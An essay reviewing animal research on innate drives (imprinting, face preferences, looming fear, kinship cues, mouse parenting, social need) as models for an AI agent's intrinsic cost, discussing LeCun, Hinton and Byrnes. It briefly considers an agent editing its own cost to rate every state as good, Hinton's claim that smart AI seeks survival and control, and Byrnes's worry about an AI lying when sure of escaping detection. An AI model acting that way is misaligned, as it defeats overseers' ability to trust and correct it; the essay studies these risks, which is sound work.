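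Adult mice starve if their AgRP neurons are destroyed, but *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* reports that destroying the same neurons in newborns has little effect on feeding. Some of the neurons' connections form only after the first week of life, and other circuits apparently take over. They don't replace the neurons completely. In the potentiation study, mice that had lost most of these neurons soon after birth had more trouble learning where food was hidden, although they performed normally in a water maze and in a test of learned fear. Evolution seems to have made eating itself robust to the loss of a particular circuit, whereas nothing would lead a machine built without a hunger term to develop one.

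Chronic pain is the most troubling case for the comparison because the drive still concerns damage to the body but no longer tracks it accurately. After nerve damage, pain can continue long after the wound has healed, and light touch may begin to hurt. In *Parabrachial nucleus circuit governs neuropathic pain-like behavior*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2020) link this kind of pain in mice to the brainstem region that also relays ordinary pain. The equivalent in a robot would be a force sensor that kept reporting a collision for months afterward.

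An agent that could edit its own cost would have an incentive to rate every state as good. Chronic pain changes the cost in the opposite direction by making harmless states feel bad, and the animal cannot undo the change by deciding that they feel fine. A drive circuit can therefore be plastic without being controlled by the learning that lowers its cost. Requiring only this separation is weaker than LeCun's requirement that the cost be hardwired. Engineers who met the weaker requirement would still need a way to repair a drive that had become too sensitive, and someone could use it to change the cost.

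## Experiments on newborn and inexperienced animals

Sensors at fixed places in the body detect sugar in the gut and sodium in the blood. But a parent or a predator can be anywhere, and an animal has to recognise it from patterns of light and sound that change with every movement. To find out how much of this recognition is innate, researchers test animals that have had little or no chance to learn it, such as chicks hatched in darkness, human babies a few minutes old, mice that have never seen a bird of prey, and monkeys that do not yet fear snakes.

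### Goslings that follow a person

Ducks, geese and chickens can walk soon after hatching, and they normally follow their mother. In 1935 the zoologist Konrad Lorenz noted that newly hatched greylag geese would follow their human keeper, but curlew chicks would not. He inferred that a curlew has an innate "schema" of a suitable companion, while a goose acquires one through experience. Biologists call this learning filial imprinting. *Mechanisms of Avian Imprinting* (Bolhuis, 1991) defines it as the process by which a young animal's social behaviour becomes limited to a particular object or class of objects.

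In a typical laboratory experiment, chicks hatch in the dark and, at about a day old, spend an hour or two near a conspicuous object such as a rotating red box. At first they approach almost anything that stands out. Afterwards they stay close to the familiar object, call shrilly when somebody removes it, and avoid new ones. The training involves no food or warmth.

The birds do have some preferences from the start. Red and blue objects attract them more than yellow and green ones. Ducklings follow objects larger than a matchbox but peck at smaller ones, a simple rule that could help them treat parents and food differently.

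### An innate bias and a learned memory

Brain lesions revealed a more specific preference in chicks. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) describes a comparison by the neuroscientist Gabriel Horn of several experiments in which researchers had destroyed the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM), a region that makes up about 3% of a chick's forebrain. The damage removed preferences for coloured boxes and cylinders but only partly removed preferences for a stuffed jungle fowl, a bird that resembles the chicken's wild ancestor. Something other than memory seemed to draw the chicks to the fowl.

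Mark Johnson, Johan Bolhuis and Horn tested this idea in 1985. They trained day-old chicks with either a stuffed hen or a red box and showed a control group only white light. Later they let each chick choose between the hen and the box. In all three groups, including the one trained on the box, chicks tested after 24 hours favoured the hen more than chicks tested after two hours, but the gap between each trained group and the controls stayed the same.

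A growing bias and a stable memory would produce this pattern if their effects add up. The following example uses invented numbers on a scale from 0 (a chick runs only towards the box) to 100 (it runs only towards the hen). The controls might score 50 after two hours and 65 after 24. If training on the hen adds 20 points and training on the box subtracts 25, the hen-trained chicks go from 70 to 85 and the box-trained chicks from 25 to 40. The growth in the bias raises every group's score by 15 points.

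The bias also appeared in chicks that had never seen anything. Bolhuis, Johnson and Horn put dark-reared chicks in running wheels, still in darkness, for two one-hour sessions at about a day old. A day later the chicks preferred the hen. Chicks left undisturbed in the incubator did not develop the preference, and the treatment worked only between roughly 20 and 40 hours after hatching. Running in the dark cannot have taught the chicks anything about hens, but the innate circuit apparently needs some stimulation before it starts to work. McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, suggests that the natural trigger is mild stress, for example from isolation.

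Johnson and Horn then looked for the feature that attracted the chicks. In 1988 they gave chicks a choice between an intact stuffed hen and increasingly damaged versions. The chicks preferred the intact hen only when the alternative had no recognisable parts left, such as a box covered with small pieces of the skin. They showed no preference for it over a box with only a hen's head and neck, a stuffed duck, or a stuffed polecat, which preys on chickens. Johnson and Horn concluded that the chicks were responding to the head and neck, and that the species did not matter.

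That conclusion rested mostly on chicks failing to choose, which can happen for many reasons. Rosa-Salva, Mayer and Vallortigara (2019), in *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks*, tested the role of the head more directly. They kept chicks in the dark and played them rhythmic sounds at about 24 hours to bring out the bias. A day later, they gave each chick 30 minutes in a running wheel between two stuffed animals. The score is the share of running towards the animal named first, so 0.5 means no preference.

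| Choice | Chicks that ran more towards the first | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Hen, or a hen cut up and scrambled | 10 of 12 | 0.63 |
| Chick, or a chick cut up and scrambled | 8 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Duck with its wings covered, or with its head covered | 10 of 11 | 0.66 |
| Polecat with its trunk covered, or with its head covered | 7 of 14 | 0.50 |

The duck result is the best evidence that a visible head matters and that the head need not belong to a chicken. The polecat result does not show how far the bias extends. Fear of a predator may have cancelled the attraction, as Rosa-Salva and colleagues suggest, or the detector may not respond to a mammal's head. The samples are small. Even in the successful tests, the chicks did more than a third of their running towards the other object, so the bias influences their choice but does not determine it.

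Chicks have to learn to recognize an individual hen because their innate bias does not distinguish one hen from another. After four 50-minute sessions with one stuffed hen, a chick can tell it from another hen with similar plumage. In 1987 Johnson and Horn showed that chicks without a working IMM could not do this, while chicks with damage to a different visual area could. They had found a year earlier that the same IMM damage left the innate, general preference for the hen intact.

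A lesion with the opposite effect would strengthen the case. A hormone experiment provides part of that evidence. Testosterone injections after hatching strengthened the preferences of chicks trained on a stuffed hen but not those of chicks trained on a box. Bolhuis and his colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the hormone affects the bias but not the learning. The location of the bias is less clear. *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala* (2019) points to one candidate area, based on a study of 25 visually inexperienced chicks.

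Chicks with IMM damage could also still learn a task rewarded by the sight of the imprinting object. The object evidently remained rewarding even though the chicks could not form a lasting attachment to it. In LeCun's terms, the damage seems to have left an intrinsic cost working but removed the knowledge that would direct it towards one particular companion.

### How the learned object comes to attract the chick

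The innate bias does not prevent chicks from remembering objects without a head and neck. Bolhuis, Johnson and Horn showed this in 1989 by waiting until dark-reared chicks had developed the bias and then training them on the red box, which the chicks still learned. The detector influences which objects a chick approaches, and so which ones it sees well, but the learning system can store almost any object.

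The IMM can even store something the chick has never seen. McCabe describes an experiment in which researchers sent electrical pulses into the IMM, either 1.5 or 4.5 times a second, for five hours in total. When the chicks later saw lights flashing at both rates, they approached the one that matched the pulses. Young birds can also learn something fairly abstract. Ducklings that had spent about half an hour with a pair of objects of the same shape later preferred a new matching pair to a new mismatched one, and ducklings trained on a mismatched pair preferred the mismatch. They had become attached to a relation between two objects, which no single patch of colour or outline supplies. Turner's reply to his critics, that imprinting relies on sensory signals, therefore fits the cue that starts imprinting better than it fits what these ducklings learned.

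The stored pattern still has to be linked to the impulse to approach. Patrick Bateson proposed a model in which a large-capacity recognition system learns what things look like and a small-capacity executive system controls behaviour. Seeing an object builds links from its representation to the executive system. Once those links have taken up part of the executive system, other objects can't use that part. Unused links weaken but can recover later. The genome would then only have to build an executive system that accepts links, much as it only has to connect the illness alarm to the amygdala.

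Such links would have to keep working as the memory changes. During the day after training, the number of IMM neurons responding to the training object rises, falls, and rises again to about three times its starting level. The right half of the IMM also helps set up a second store elsewhere in the brain, which can allow the chick to recognise the object even after researchers remove the IMM. Despite these changes, the chick approaches the right object. Sleep seems to help. In one experiment, chicks that rested for six hours soon after training had a preference score of 85 out of 100, where 50 means no preference, while chicks that rested only later scored 56. Nobody has established where the second store is, so it is unclear how the brain keeps a changing memory connected to the same behaviour.

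Lorenz believed that imprinting happened only during a fixed early period. Eckhard Hess reported in 1959 that ducklings responded most at about 15 hours old and hardly at all at 30. But Smith and Nott, using an object that also made sounds, got chicks to start following it as late as ten days after hatching. Researchers now speak of a sensitive period, a stage without sharp limits when an experience has more effect than at other times. Imprinting itself helps end this period, because a chick that has become attached to one object avoids others and so learns little about them. If researchers force it to stay near a new object, it can get over its fear and become attached again. Horn suggested that chicks can still learn what new objects look like but find it harder to link this knowledge to approach. If he was right, a designer could limit the time in which new concepts can connect to a drive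 while the world model keeps learning.

### Faces in the first hour of life

Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975), in *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, moved patterns in front of 40 babies with a median age of nine minutes, who had not yet seen a real face. The babies turned their heads and eyes to follow a drawing of a face more than they did to follow either of two scrambled versions or a blank shape.

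Other researchers largely ignored this finding until Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues (1991), in *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, reproduced it. A second experiment, in a different maternity hospital, suggested that both the arrangement of the features and some aspects of the features themselves affected tracking in the first hour of life. In a third, the researchers studied tracking over the first five months and found that it declined during the second month. Other methods have given less consistent results, especially showing babies two still patterns and timing how long they look at each.

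Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, propose two processes to explain the early preference and its later replacement. CONSPEC is structural information about faces, present at birth, that guides where newborns look. CONLERN learns what other people look like and, in humans, does not influence looking until about two months of age. Johnson, Senju and Tomalski (2015) recall in *The two-process theory of face processing* that the theory drew directly on Horn's work with chicks. The evidence for it is weaker in humans, because researchers cannot damage babies' brains or keep babies in darkness and have to infer the two processes mainly from behaviour at different ages.

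Some researchers doubt that the newborn bias is specific to faces. Morton, Johnson and Maurer (1990) discuss a rival account, the linear systems model, which treats any picture as a sum of striped patterns of different widths and orientations. The amplitude spectrum gives the contrast of each set of stripes, and the phase spectrum gives its position. In this model, only the amplitude spectrum influences what newborns prefer to look at, so a meaningless pattern with the same amplitude spectrum as a face would attract them just as much. Scrambling a face generally changes both spectra, so newborns' tracking of scrambled drawings cannot show which account is right.

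Another proposal is that newborns prefer patterns with more elements in the upper half, like a face with its two eyes above one mouth. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* (2018) reports that newborns prefer such top-heavy patterns even when they are not faces, and that by three months only the preference for faces remains. The review also reports that newborns prefer their mother's face to a stranger's. They must have learned this preference, which is evidence against the claim that CONLERN has no influence until two months.

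The rival theories are hard to separate using real faces. *Face Processing in Early Development* (2022) concludes that when a baby meets a masked adult, a CONSPEC detector should still respond because the eyes remain visible. A top-heavy detector should respond too, unless the baby takes the upper edge of the mask for the border of the face, which would put the eyes in the lower part of the pattern. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* (2011) tested chicks and human newborns with the same faces and with visual noise matched to the faces on some properties. Visually inexperienced chicks prefer images of human faces, according to Rosa-Salva and colleagues. A detector that responds when a chick looks at a person is unlikely to contain much detail about either species.

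For grounding, it may not matter whether evolution selected the detector for faces or for top-heavy patterns, because most top-heavy patterns that come close to a newborn, move and make sounds are probably faces. The difference matters in a nursery full of toys and screens, where the two theories predict different mistakes.

### A dark disc overhead

Melis Yilmaz and Markus Meister introduced a test in 2013 in which a mouse explores a box with a screen for a ceiling. A dark disc on the screen expands rapidly, as the outline of a diving hawk would. The mouse usually runs or freezes, according to *An ethologically relevant paradigm to assess defensive response* (2024). *The neural circuits of innate fear* (2016) reports that the response can begin within 250 milliseconds, which leaves little time for elaborate processing.

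*Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli* (2018) tested 58 adult male mice that had never seen the disc. When it expanded three times in three seconds, the mice either fled and then froze or froze immediately. The study traced the two reactions to separate midbrain circuits. Both start in the superior colliculus, a layered midbrain structure that receives most of the output of a rodent's eyes. Overhead shadows activate it, stimulating it produces defensive behaviour, and damaging it weakens the reaction to approaching objects. Byrnes's example of a mouse with a built-in bird detector therefore resembles a fairly well-mapped system in real mice.

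These mice had already seen many other things, so their response can be called innate only with caution. In *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice* (2022), 11 of 12 mice aged 16 days, only a few days after their eyes opened, did not flee from the disc, although some froze. Their movement was still immature, which may partly explain why they did not flee. The chick experiments are stronger evidence of an innate response because the birds had seen nothing before the test.

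Learning plays a smaller part here than in imprinting. In *Off Starburst Amacrine Cells in the Retina Trigger Looming-Evoked Fear Responses* (2023), mice that had become used to the arena the day before ran into a shelter when the disc appeared. Their alarm was presumably innate, but they had to learn where the shelter was.

### Fear that needs a demonstration

In *Prefrontal influences on the function of the neural circuitry underlying anxious temperament* (2022), rhesus monkeys took longest to reach for food beside a real snake, less time when the snake was fake and the least time when the object was neutral. The study describes the species as naturally fearful of snakes. But *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* recounts an experiment by Susan Mineka and her colleagues in which monkeys that initially had no fear of snakes watched their parents react fearfully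 to real, toy and model snakes. Five of the six observers quickly became afraid too, and their fear carried over to other snake-like objects and to new places.

When Mineka and Michael Cook first showed monkeys a calm companion with a snake, those monkeys later learned less fear, or none, from a frightened monkey, according to *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* (2026).

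Cook and Mineka then used edited videotapes to show a monkey's fright together with either snakes or flowers. The viewers learned to fear the snakes but not the flowers. They saw fright in both cases, so the difference must come from a bias the viewers already had. The simplest explanation is that an innate sensitivity to something about snakes makes them easy to connect with fear, without causing fear by itself. Psychologists call this prepared learning. The result does not identify the feature, which could be as crude as a long, curved shape. Monkeys that have never encountered a snake may also have learned something relevant from other objects.

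The arrangement requires the observer to see something snake-like and a frightened companion at the same time. This prevents some false alarms, because a vine resembles a snake but rarely frightens the other monkeys.

### When the wrong object is there

Chicks, babies and monkeys appear to combine a simple innate circuit with a more powerful learner. The circuit detects a few crude features and has the most influence at a certain age or in a certain situation, while the learner picks up the details. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* (2015) describes CONSPEC as a circuit of this kind, which sits beneath the cortex and guides it towards faces. Computational models that learn from crude detectors have the same design, and the animal experiments show that brains can use something like it.

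A broad detector works only if the right object is usually there when it fires. Suppose a chick's detector responds equally to hens and polecats, and 99 of every 100 head-and-neck shapes the chick meets in its first two days belong to hens. The chick will approach the right kind of animal 99% of the time without being able to tell the two apart. If the only such shape it meets belongs to its keeper, the same detector will be wrong every time. McCabe similarly says that a broad preference could be adaptive where a chick has more of its own kind around it than predators.

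Timing helps a young animal meet the right individual to imprint on, but laboratory tests may not reproduce that encounter. *Maternal and peer imprinting in mallard ducklings* simulated conditions in the nest and found that ducklings preferred stuffed ducklings to a stuffed hen. The study suggests that ducklings become visually attached to their mother only after they leave the nest and start to follow her. An engineer copying this method would have to control what a robot meets during its sensitive period, because a better detector won't help if nobody suitable comes into view.

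In the laboratory, chicks have become attached to boxes, cylinders, coloured balls and the appearance of the pen they grew up in. Some of these mistaken attachments can be reversed. Chicks that had lived with a ball of one colour for three days switched their preference after three days with a ball of another colour, though in a later experiment the old preference returned after the birds had spent three days alone. Attachment to a natural first object is harder to replace. Boakes and Panter exposed chicks to either a live hen or a moving toy windmill, and then to a moving cup. Only the chicks that had started with the windmill became attached to the cup. Bolhuis and Trooster found the same asymmetry between a stuffed hen and a red box, which suggests that the innate bias helps maintain a suitable attachment after it has formed.

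Early experience can also shape mate choice, through a related process called sexual imprinting. Male zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches, with at most one zebra-finch sibling, later preferred only Bengalese-finch females. Among males with two to four zebra-finch siblings, many directed at least some of their courtship song to a female of their own species, and some preferred her.

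## Evidence on social drives: kin, offspring and the feelings of others

Imprinting makes a chick follow its mother, but the chick can do so without minding whether she is hurt. Safety researchers who want to copy innate drives are mostly interested in care: a parent's concern for its young, help between relatives, and distress at another person's pain. No single sensor detects that someone is a relative or that a friend is in trouble, so these drives are a harder test of the comparison with AI agents than hunger or salt appetite.

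### Hinton's mothers and LeCun's guardrails

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for his work on neural networks, proposed that developers give AI "maternal instincts". "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. He expects any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, as Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. Hinton therefore thinks that people cannot stay safe by dominating machines more intelligent than themselves. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

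He added that most of these AI mothers would not want to lose the instinct, because they would not want people to die. An agent that cares about someone does have a reason to go on caring, but this argument applies only after somebody has created the instinct. Even then, "most" is not very reassuring if a single exception could do great harm.

LeCun, then at Meta, replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was describing a simplified version of an approach LeCun had advocated for years, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. In this approach, which LeCun calls "objective-driven AI", a system can act only to achieve the goals its designers give it, within strict guardrails. His examples were subservience to humans, empathy, and many low-level rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding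 a kitchen knife. He wrote that these hardwired objectives would be the AI equivalent of instincts and drives in animals and humans.

Hinton and LeCun agree less than this reply implies. Hinton said that keeping AI permanently subservient would not work, while LeCun counts subservience among his main guardrails. Caring for someone can conflict with obeying them, as when a mother stops her baby from crawling off the bed. An objective for obedience would have to track what people tell the machine to do, while one for care would have to track how they are faring. LeCun narrows the gap by noting that parental instincts sometimes include deference to offspring.

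He also pointed out that humans and many other species extend these instincts to other species, protecting and befriending helpless or cute creatures, even ones they might otherwise eat. This gives some hope that a machine could care about a different kind of being. It also suggests that the instinct responds to broad signs of helplessness, which is roughly how a cuckoo chick gets a smaller bird to feed it. Most of the people an AI would have to look after are adults, who show few of those signs.

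The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that computers lack the biology on which maternal care depends. That is a good reason not to expect a machine to develop maternal feelings just because its makers want it to. The objection is weaker against LeCun's design, which needs an intrinsic cost that rises when people suffer but does not depend on what the machine feels. But if hormones and bodies are essential to producing care, engineers would have to find out what they contribute and build a substitute. Research on mouse parents shows part of what they contribute.

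### Who counts as a sibling

Natural selection can favour helping close relatives because they carry many of the same genes, but people cannot see who shares their genes. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) looked for the cues that people use instead to recognise siblings. They compared people's childhood experience of each sibling with how much they helped that sibling, how much the idea of sex with the sibling disgusted them, and how wrong they thought sibling incest was among other people.

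Two cues predicted the answers: having seen one's own mother care for the sibling as a newborn, and the number of years the two children had lived together. Only the older sibling can have the first cue. As the researchers had predicted, the years of living together mattered mainly for people without that cue. They concluded that the brain combines the cues into one estimate of relatedness for each familiar person, the kinship index, which affects both helping and sexual aversion.

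A simple rule with invented numbers reproduces the pattern. The index K is 1 for anyone who saw their mother nursing the sibling. For everyone else, it is the number of years spent together divided by 18, up to a maximum of 1. If a boy sees his mother nursing his newborn sister and leaves home four years later, his index for her is 1, while hers for him is 4/18, or about 0.22. He should therefore have a stronger sense that they are siblings than she does, although each is equally related to the other.

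The newborn cue is relevant to the grounding problem because a child needs more than a simple sensory feature to detect it. The child has to know which woman is its mother before it can notice her nursing another baby. If the kinship index is innate, its fixed rule must somehow refer to a particular person whom the child has learned to recognise. Early attachment could determine who that person is, much as imprinting determines whom a duckling follows, but this is a guess about the mechanism, and the questionnaires cannot test it.

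Some of the best evidence on the effects of growing up together comes from unrelated children. In many Israeli kibbutzim, children of similar age lived together in communal children's houses. Joseph Shepher reported in 1971 that among nearly 3,000 marriages of people raised in kibbutzim, only 14 were between members of the same peer group, and none of those couples had been together throughout their first six years. In Taiwan, Arthur Wolf studied marriages in which a family had adopted a small girl and raised her with her future husband. These couples had fewer children and divorced more often than others. Both findings fit Edvard Westermarck's 1891 proposal that growing up together dampens later sexual interest.

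These findings have other possible explanations. A peer group contained few possible partners, and young people met many others during military service, so one would expect few marriages within the group even without aversion. The adopted Taiwanese girls may have had unhappy childhoods, which could also have damaged their marriages. Shor and Simchai (2009) interviewed 60 people who had grown up in kibbutz peer groups. Many recalled being attracted to their peers, and few described anything like aversion. Lieberman and Lobel (2012), however, found that people who had lived longer with a kibbutz peer were more willing to help that peer and more averse to sex with them.

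These results can both be right, because an effect that grows with time spent together can still leave plenty of attraction. Both studies rely on adults' reports of their childhood, and researchers cannot randomly assign children to households, so the evidence for the cues is decent but correlational. The kinship index is less well established, because researchers have inferred it from attitudes and have not found a circuit that computes it.

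### Parents and killers

Mouse parenting is much better understood at the level of neurons. Calling it an "instinct" can mislead, because virgin male mice typically attack pups. Virgin females and sexually experienced mice of both sexes usually look after them.

Wu, Dulac and colleagues (2014) traced part of this difference to the vomeronasal system, which detects chemical signals from other animals. Virgin males with a genetic defect in this system cared for pups instead of attacking them. The wiring for paternal care is evidently present in males that would normally kill pups, and a chemical signal helps keep it from controlling their behaviour.

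The same team found neurons that are active during parenting in both sexes. They contain a peptide called galanin and lie in the medial preoptic area, a region in and around the hypothalamus. Destroying them severely impaired parental behaviour in males and females. Activating them with light in virgin males suppressed attacks on pups and made the males groom the pups instead. Both manipulations also changed other behaviour, as destroying the neurons affected mating in males and activating them reduced aggression between males.

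Kohl and colleagues (2018) showed that these neurons form several pools, each projecting to a different part of the brain. The whole population was active whenever the mice were parenting, but stimulating one pathway affected grooming, another the motivation to reach pups, and a third the animal's interest in other adults. The neurons receive input from many regions, and the activity of those inputs depends on the animal's sex and reproductive state.

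Maternal instinct in a mouse is thus a set of separate controls that the animal's condition can turn up or down. A designer copying it would have to decide what takes the place of that condition. Suppose a cost contains the term −gp, where p is the strength of the signal from an infant and g is the agent's parental state. When g = 1, the infant's presence lowers the cost, so the agent will seek it out. When g = −1, the infant's presence raises the cost, so the agent has a reason to get rid of it, even though it detects the infant equally well.

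The change in males also shows how evolution can do without a direct test of paternity. Males become less likely to kill pups about three weeks after mating, roughly when their own pups would be born. A male's body can register mating and the passage of time, but not fatherhood. The rule works because the pups he meets at that time are usually his, though it would also protect another male's litter.

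Part of parenting is learned. Mouse pups that stray from the nest make ultrasonic calls, and mothers carry them back, but virgin females without experience of pups mostly ignore the calls. They begin to retrieve pups after living with a mother and her litter. Marlin and colleagues (2015) found that retrieval depended on the left auditory cortex, and that virgins learned it faster when that area received oxytocin, a hormone that also acts as a signal within the brain. Pairing oxytocin with pup calls made the responses of neurons in the auditory cortex more like those in mothers, because inhibition in the circuit became better matched to excitation.

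Schiavo and colleagues (2020) then found that the virgins' brains and behaviour were already somewhat sensitive to calls with the most common rhythm. Living with pups broadened this sensitivity to the wider range of rhythms that real pups produce, and when the researchers played artificial calls during that period, the range shifted to match them. This is much like a crude detector training a better one.

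These experiments partly answer Thagard's objection. In the auditory cortex, oxytocin seems to mark certain sounds as important so that the circuit learns them, and a program can change a learning rate without any hormone. Other effects of pregnancy and birth, such as the changes in what drives the galanin neurons, are harder to program because researchers don't yet know exactly what they compute. Building a machine that notices when an adult is in difficulty and is motivated to help would also take much more than reproducing how a mouse retrieves a squeaking pup.

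### The need for company

LeCun's list of drives includes human company, for which there is no obvious sensor, but Liu and colleagues (2025) found that mice do rely on one. After several days alone, a mouse interacts with others much more than usual, just as an animal eats more after a fast. In the hypothalamic preoptic nucleus, one group of neurons is active during isolation, and another, directly connected to it, becomes active at reunion. Manipulating these neurons showed that the first group promotes the search for company and the second promotes satiety.

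This looks like the hunger system, with one signal for need and another for satiety, except that the satiety signal apparently detects company through touch. Mice that could see, hear and smell others through a barrier but not touch them still behaved as if they had been alone. Isolated mice also preferred a tunnel lined with soft cloth to a bare one, which suggests that soft material can partly substitute for another mouse.

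Touch is a good cue that others are nearby for an animal that sleeps in a heap with its nestmates, but it doesn't indicate who they are or how they feel. A robot with a drive copied from this circuit would need a skin that senses touch, and contact with a cushion might be enough to satisfy the drive. People can feel less lonely after a phone call, so relief from loneliness in humans must depend on more than touch, and the mouse experiments don't explain how.

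Byrnes mentions this work when he lists social drives that he thinks have their own circuits in the hypothalamus, including play, love, lust and a wish to feel feared. He sees little use for most of them in AI, but he wants to understand sympathy and the wish for approval.

### How sympathy might work

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint by Byrnes, asks how an innate circuit could react to something like an insult, when the brain's understanding of insults consists of learned patterns without labels. His answer combines crude visual detectors in the superior colliculus, supervised learning in the amygdala, and signals from the brainstem that direct attention and adjust learning rates. The account goes roughly as follows for somebody thinking about a friend, Zoe:

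1. The learned detector of other people, which innate cues train, responds to the thought of Zoe even when she is in another town.
2. The brain also learns concepts for its own feelings. Innate circuits take part in producing those feelings, so they can supply the labels.
3. When somebody imagines how Zoe feels, the concepts for the same feelings in oneself become briefly active. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation.
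4. A circuit in the hypothalamus receives the news that the current thought concerns a person and that it involves, say, displeasure. It then issues a reward or a punishment.

The circuit receives two fairly simple signals at the same moment, and the observer's thinking has connected them to the right situation. The label for Zoe's pain therefore comes from the observer's own pain, and the circuit never has to locate the concept "Zoe is in pain".

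The reward also depends on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and its everyday effects depend on whether that person is thinking about oneself. Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, names four results:

| | The other person's mind is on something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: I feel good when they feel good | Approval Reward: I want them to like and admire me |
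| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I feel good when they suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

A rough formula for the table is r = kav, where r is the reward, v is the other person's feeling as one imagines it (from −1 to 1), k is 1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, and a is the arousal that thoughts of this person cause. Byrnes doesn't give this equation, but he does say that the wish for someone's approval grows with that arousal. If a = 0.5 and v = −0.8, a friend's misery gives a reward of −0.4 and an enemy's gives +0.4. For an AI, Byrnes suggests always keeping k positive, which would remove the bottom row of the table.

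He suspects this would have some side effects. If sympathy works by briefly simulating another person's emotion, an AI without any capacity for spite might be unable to understand a spiteful person this way. He considers allowing spite at very low levels, or only during training, or finding a workaround that does not imitate biology.

### Which steps have evidence

The proposal is a chain, and the evidence is strongest at its start.

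| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Innate detection of other individuals | Good for chicks and newborn babies, though the features remain in dispute |
| Learned prediction of an innate signal | Good for flavours and illness in mice, untested for thoughts of a person |
| Labels for one's own feelings | Plausible, with no direct test of Byrnes's mechanism |
| Reuse of those labels for other people | Suggestive brain scans |
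| A circuit that turns the combination into reward | Hypothetical |

Singer and colleagues (2004) began this line of brain-scan research by scanning women while either they or their partners received a painful shock. Parts of the insula and the cingulate cortex were active in both conditions, as would be expected if imagining another's pain uses some of the same brain processes as feeling one's own. But a region contains millions of neurons, and two different patterns can activate the same region. Krishnan and colleagues (2016) found that the detailed pattern for felt pain did not predict the response to seeing someone else's, and vice versa. This makes it less likely that the brain reuses the whole process, but it does not rule out Byrnes's version, which requires only a brief signal that an innate circuit can detect.

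In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes calls the cell groups behind the circuit hypothesised and says that nobody has pinned down all the details of the wish for approval. The galanin and isolation neurons show that the hypothalamus contains dedicated circuits for social behaviour, which makes another such circuit more credible. But these neurons respond to pups and to touch, and neither experiment tested a response to another animal's feelings. Some people, including those with psychopathy, seem to lack much of this response, so whatever produces it can evidently fail without destroying intelligence.

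### Pride when nobody is watching

In Byrnes's account, Approval Reward depends on a person's own thoughts. Someone who imagines a friend's admiration gets some of the reward at once, even if the friend will never find out. This would explain why people follow rules in private, whereas a reward for visible obedience would teach them only to avoid getting caught.

Byrnes thinks this happens thousands of times a day. He argues, for example, that a person saving for a car, who seems to accept discomfort now for a benefit in three months, usually enjoys the saving itself from the first day because they are proud of the plan. The example is persuasive but rests on introspection, and someone who simply wanted the car might save in the same way.

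Byrnes thinks agents of the kind LeCun proposes would have no Approval Reward unless programmers wrote it into the reward function, which programmers do not know how to do. This is another case of the grounding problem, since the fixed part would need to read concepts of other people's feelings from a learned model. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers three ways of making those concepts readable from outside the model. The AI could have human-like emotions and learn to label them as people might. Engineers could let it watch many videos and then search its network for concepts of emotion. Or they could write this part of the model by hand, which Byrnes considers close to incoherent because most of what matters about an emotion is how it relates to everything else in the world.

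Byrnes leans towards searching the network, but engineers must then decide when to stop correcting the labels. If they keep training the agent's reactions on new labels, the agent will eventually meet situations in which the labels no longer match what people meant. If they stop, the old reactions will go out of date, like a frozen cost. Byrnes finds both options unpleasant but mostly prefers to keep updating, partly because this is how things already work among humans.

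A machine with working sympathy could also fail to extend it to people, or extend it to the wrong things. Byrnes worries about an AI that is as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, and about one that spends resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Better detectors would reduce both errors but might not eliminate them, because people partly choose whom to empathise with. Somebody who finds another's suffering unpleasant can end the unpleasantness by ceasing to think of the sufferer as a person who matters. In the formula, this changes k or a without helping anyone.

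Byrnes thinks even correctly aimed sympathy would be dangerous on its own, because it could lead an AI to his heroin scenario. He hopes the wish for approval would restrain sympathy by making the AI respect people's preferences and take pride in honesty. How strong each drive should be is an open question. He infers that some intermediate strength of sympathy should work, since very weak sympathy would do nothing and very strong sympathy would overwhelm everything else. That is reasonable for a single fixed situation, but a strength that balances the drives well in the laboratory might no longer do so after the AI has become more powerful.

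His main worry about approval is that it may not restrain a powerful AI. When he is tempted to say something untrue, he pictures himself being caught and ashamed, but a superintelligent AI might be so sure of escaping detection that it would not imagine this. On the other hand, he also avoids lies that nobody would mind, and he readily annoys people by disagreeing with them when he is confident he is right. He concludes that pride in being honest can survive without a risk of exposure, but only if the motivation develops in the right way. Hinton's example of a mother and baby gives him some support, because the mother looks after the baby even though it cannot punish her. However, her care probably depends on circuits of the kind found in mouse parents, which work without any admiration from the baby.

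### Can genes specify social status?

Byrnes argues that social status cannot be an innate goal because the concept is too abstract for the genome to locate. He was replying to a reader who suggested in July 2026 that even people who seem devoted to the truth subconsciously choose their subjects for status. If evolution could wire the brain to want something as abstract as status, engineers might hope to do the same with human welfare.

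Byrnes compared the genome to the source code that trains an image classifier from random starting weights on data the programmer doesn't control. No edit to that code would leave the trained classifier confused about the shape of Toyota Camry tyres and nothing else. Similarly, he argued, genes can lead people to want status, since many people plainly do, but cannot target that desire specifically. The argument resembles the one in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, but Byrnes also offers a mechanism for what happens instead.

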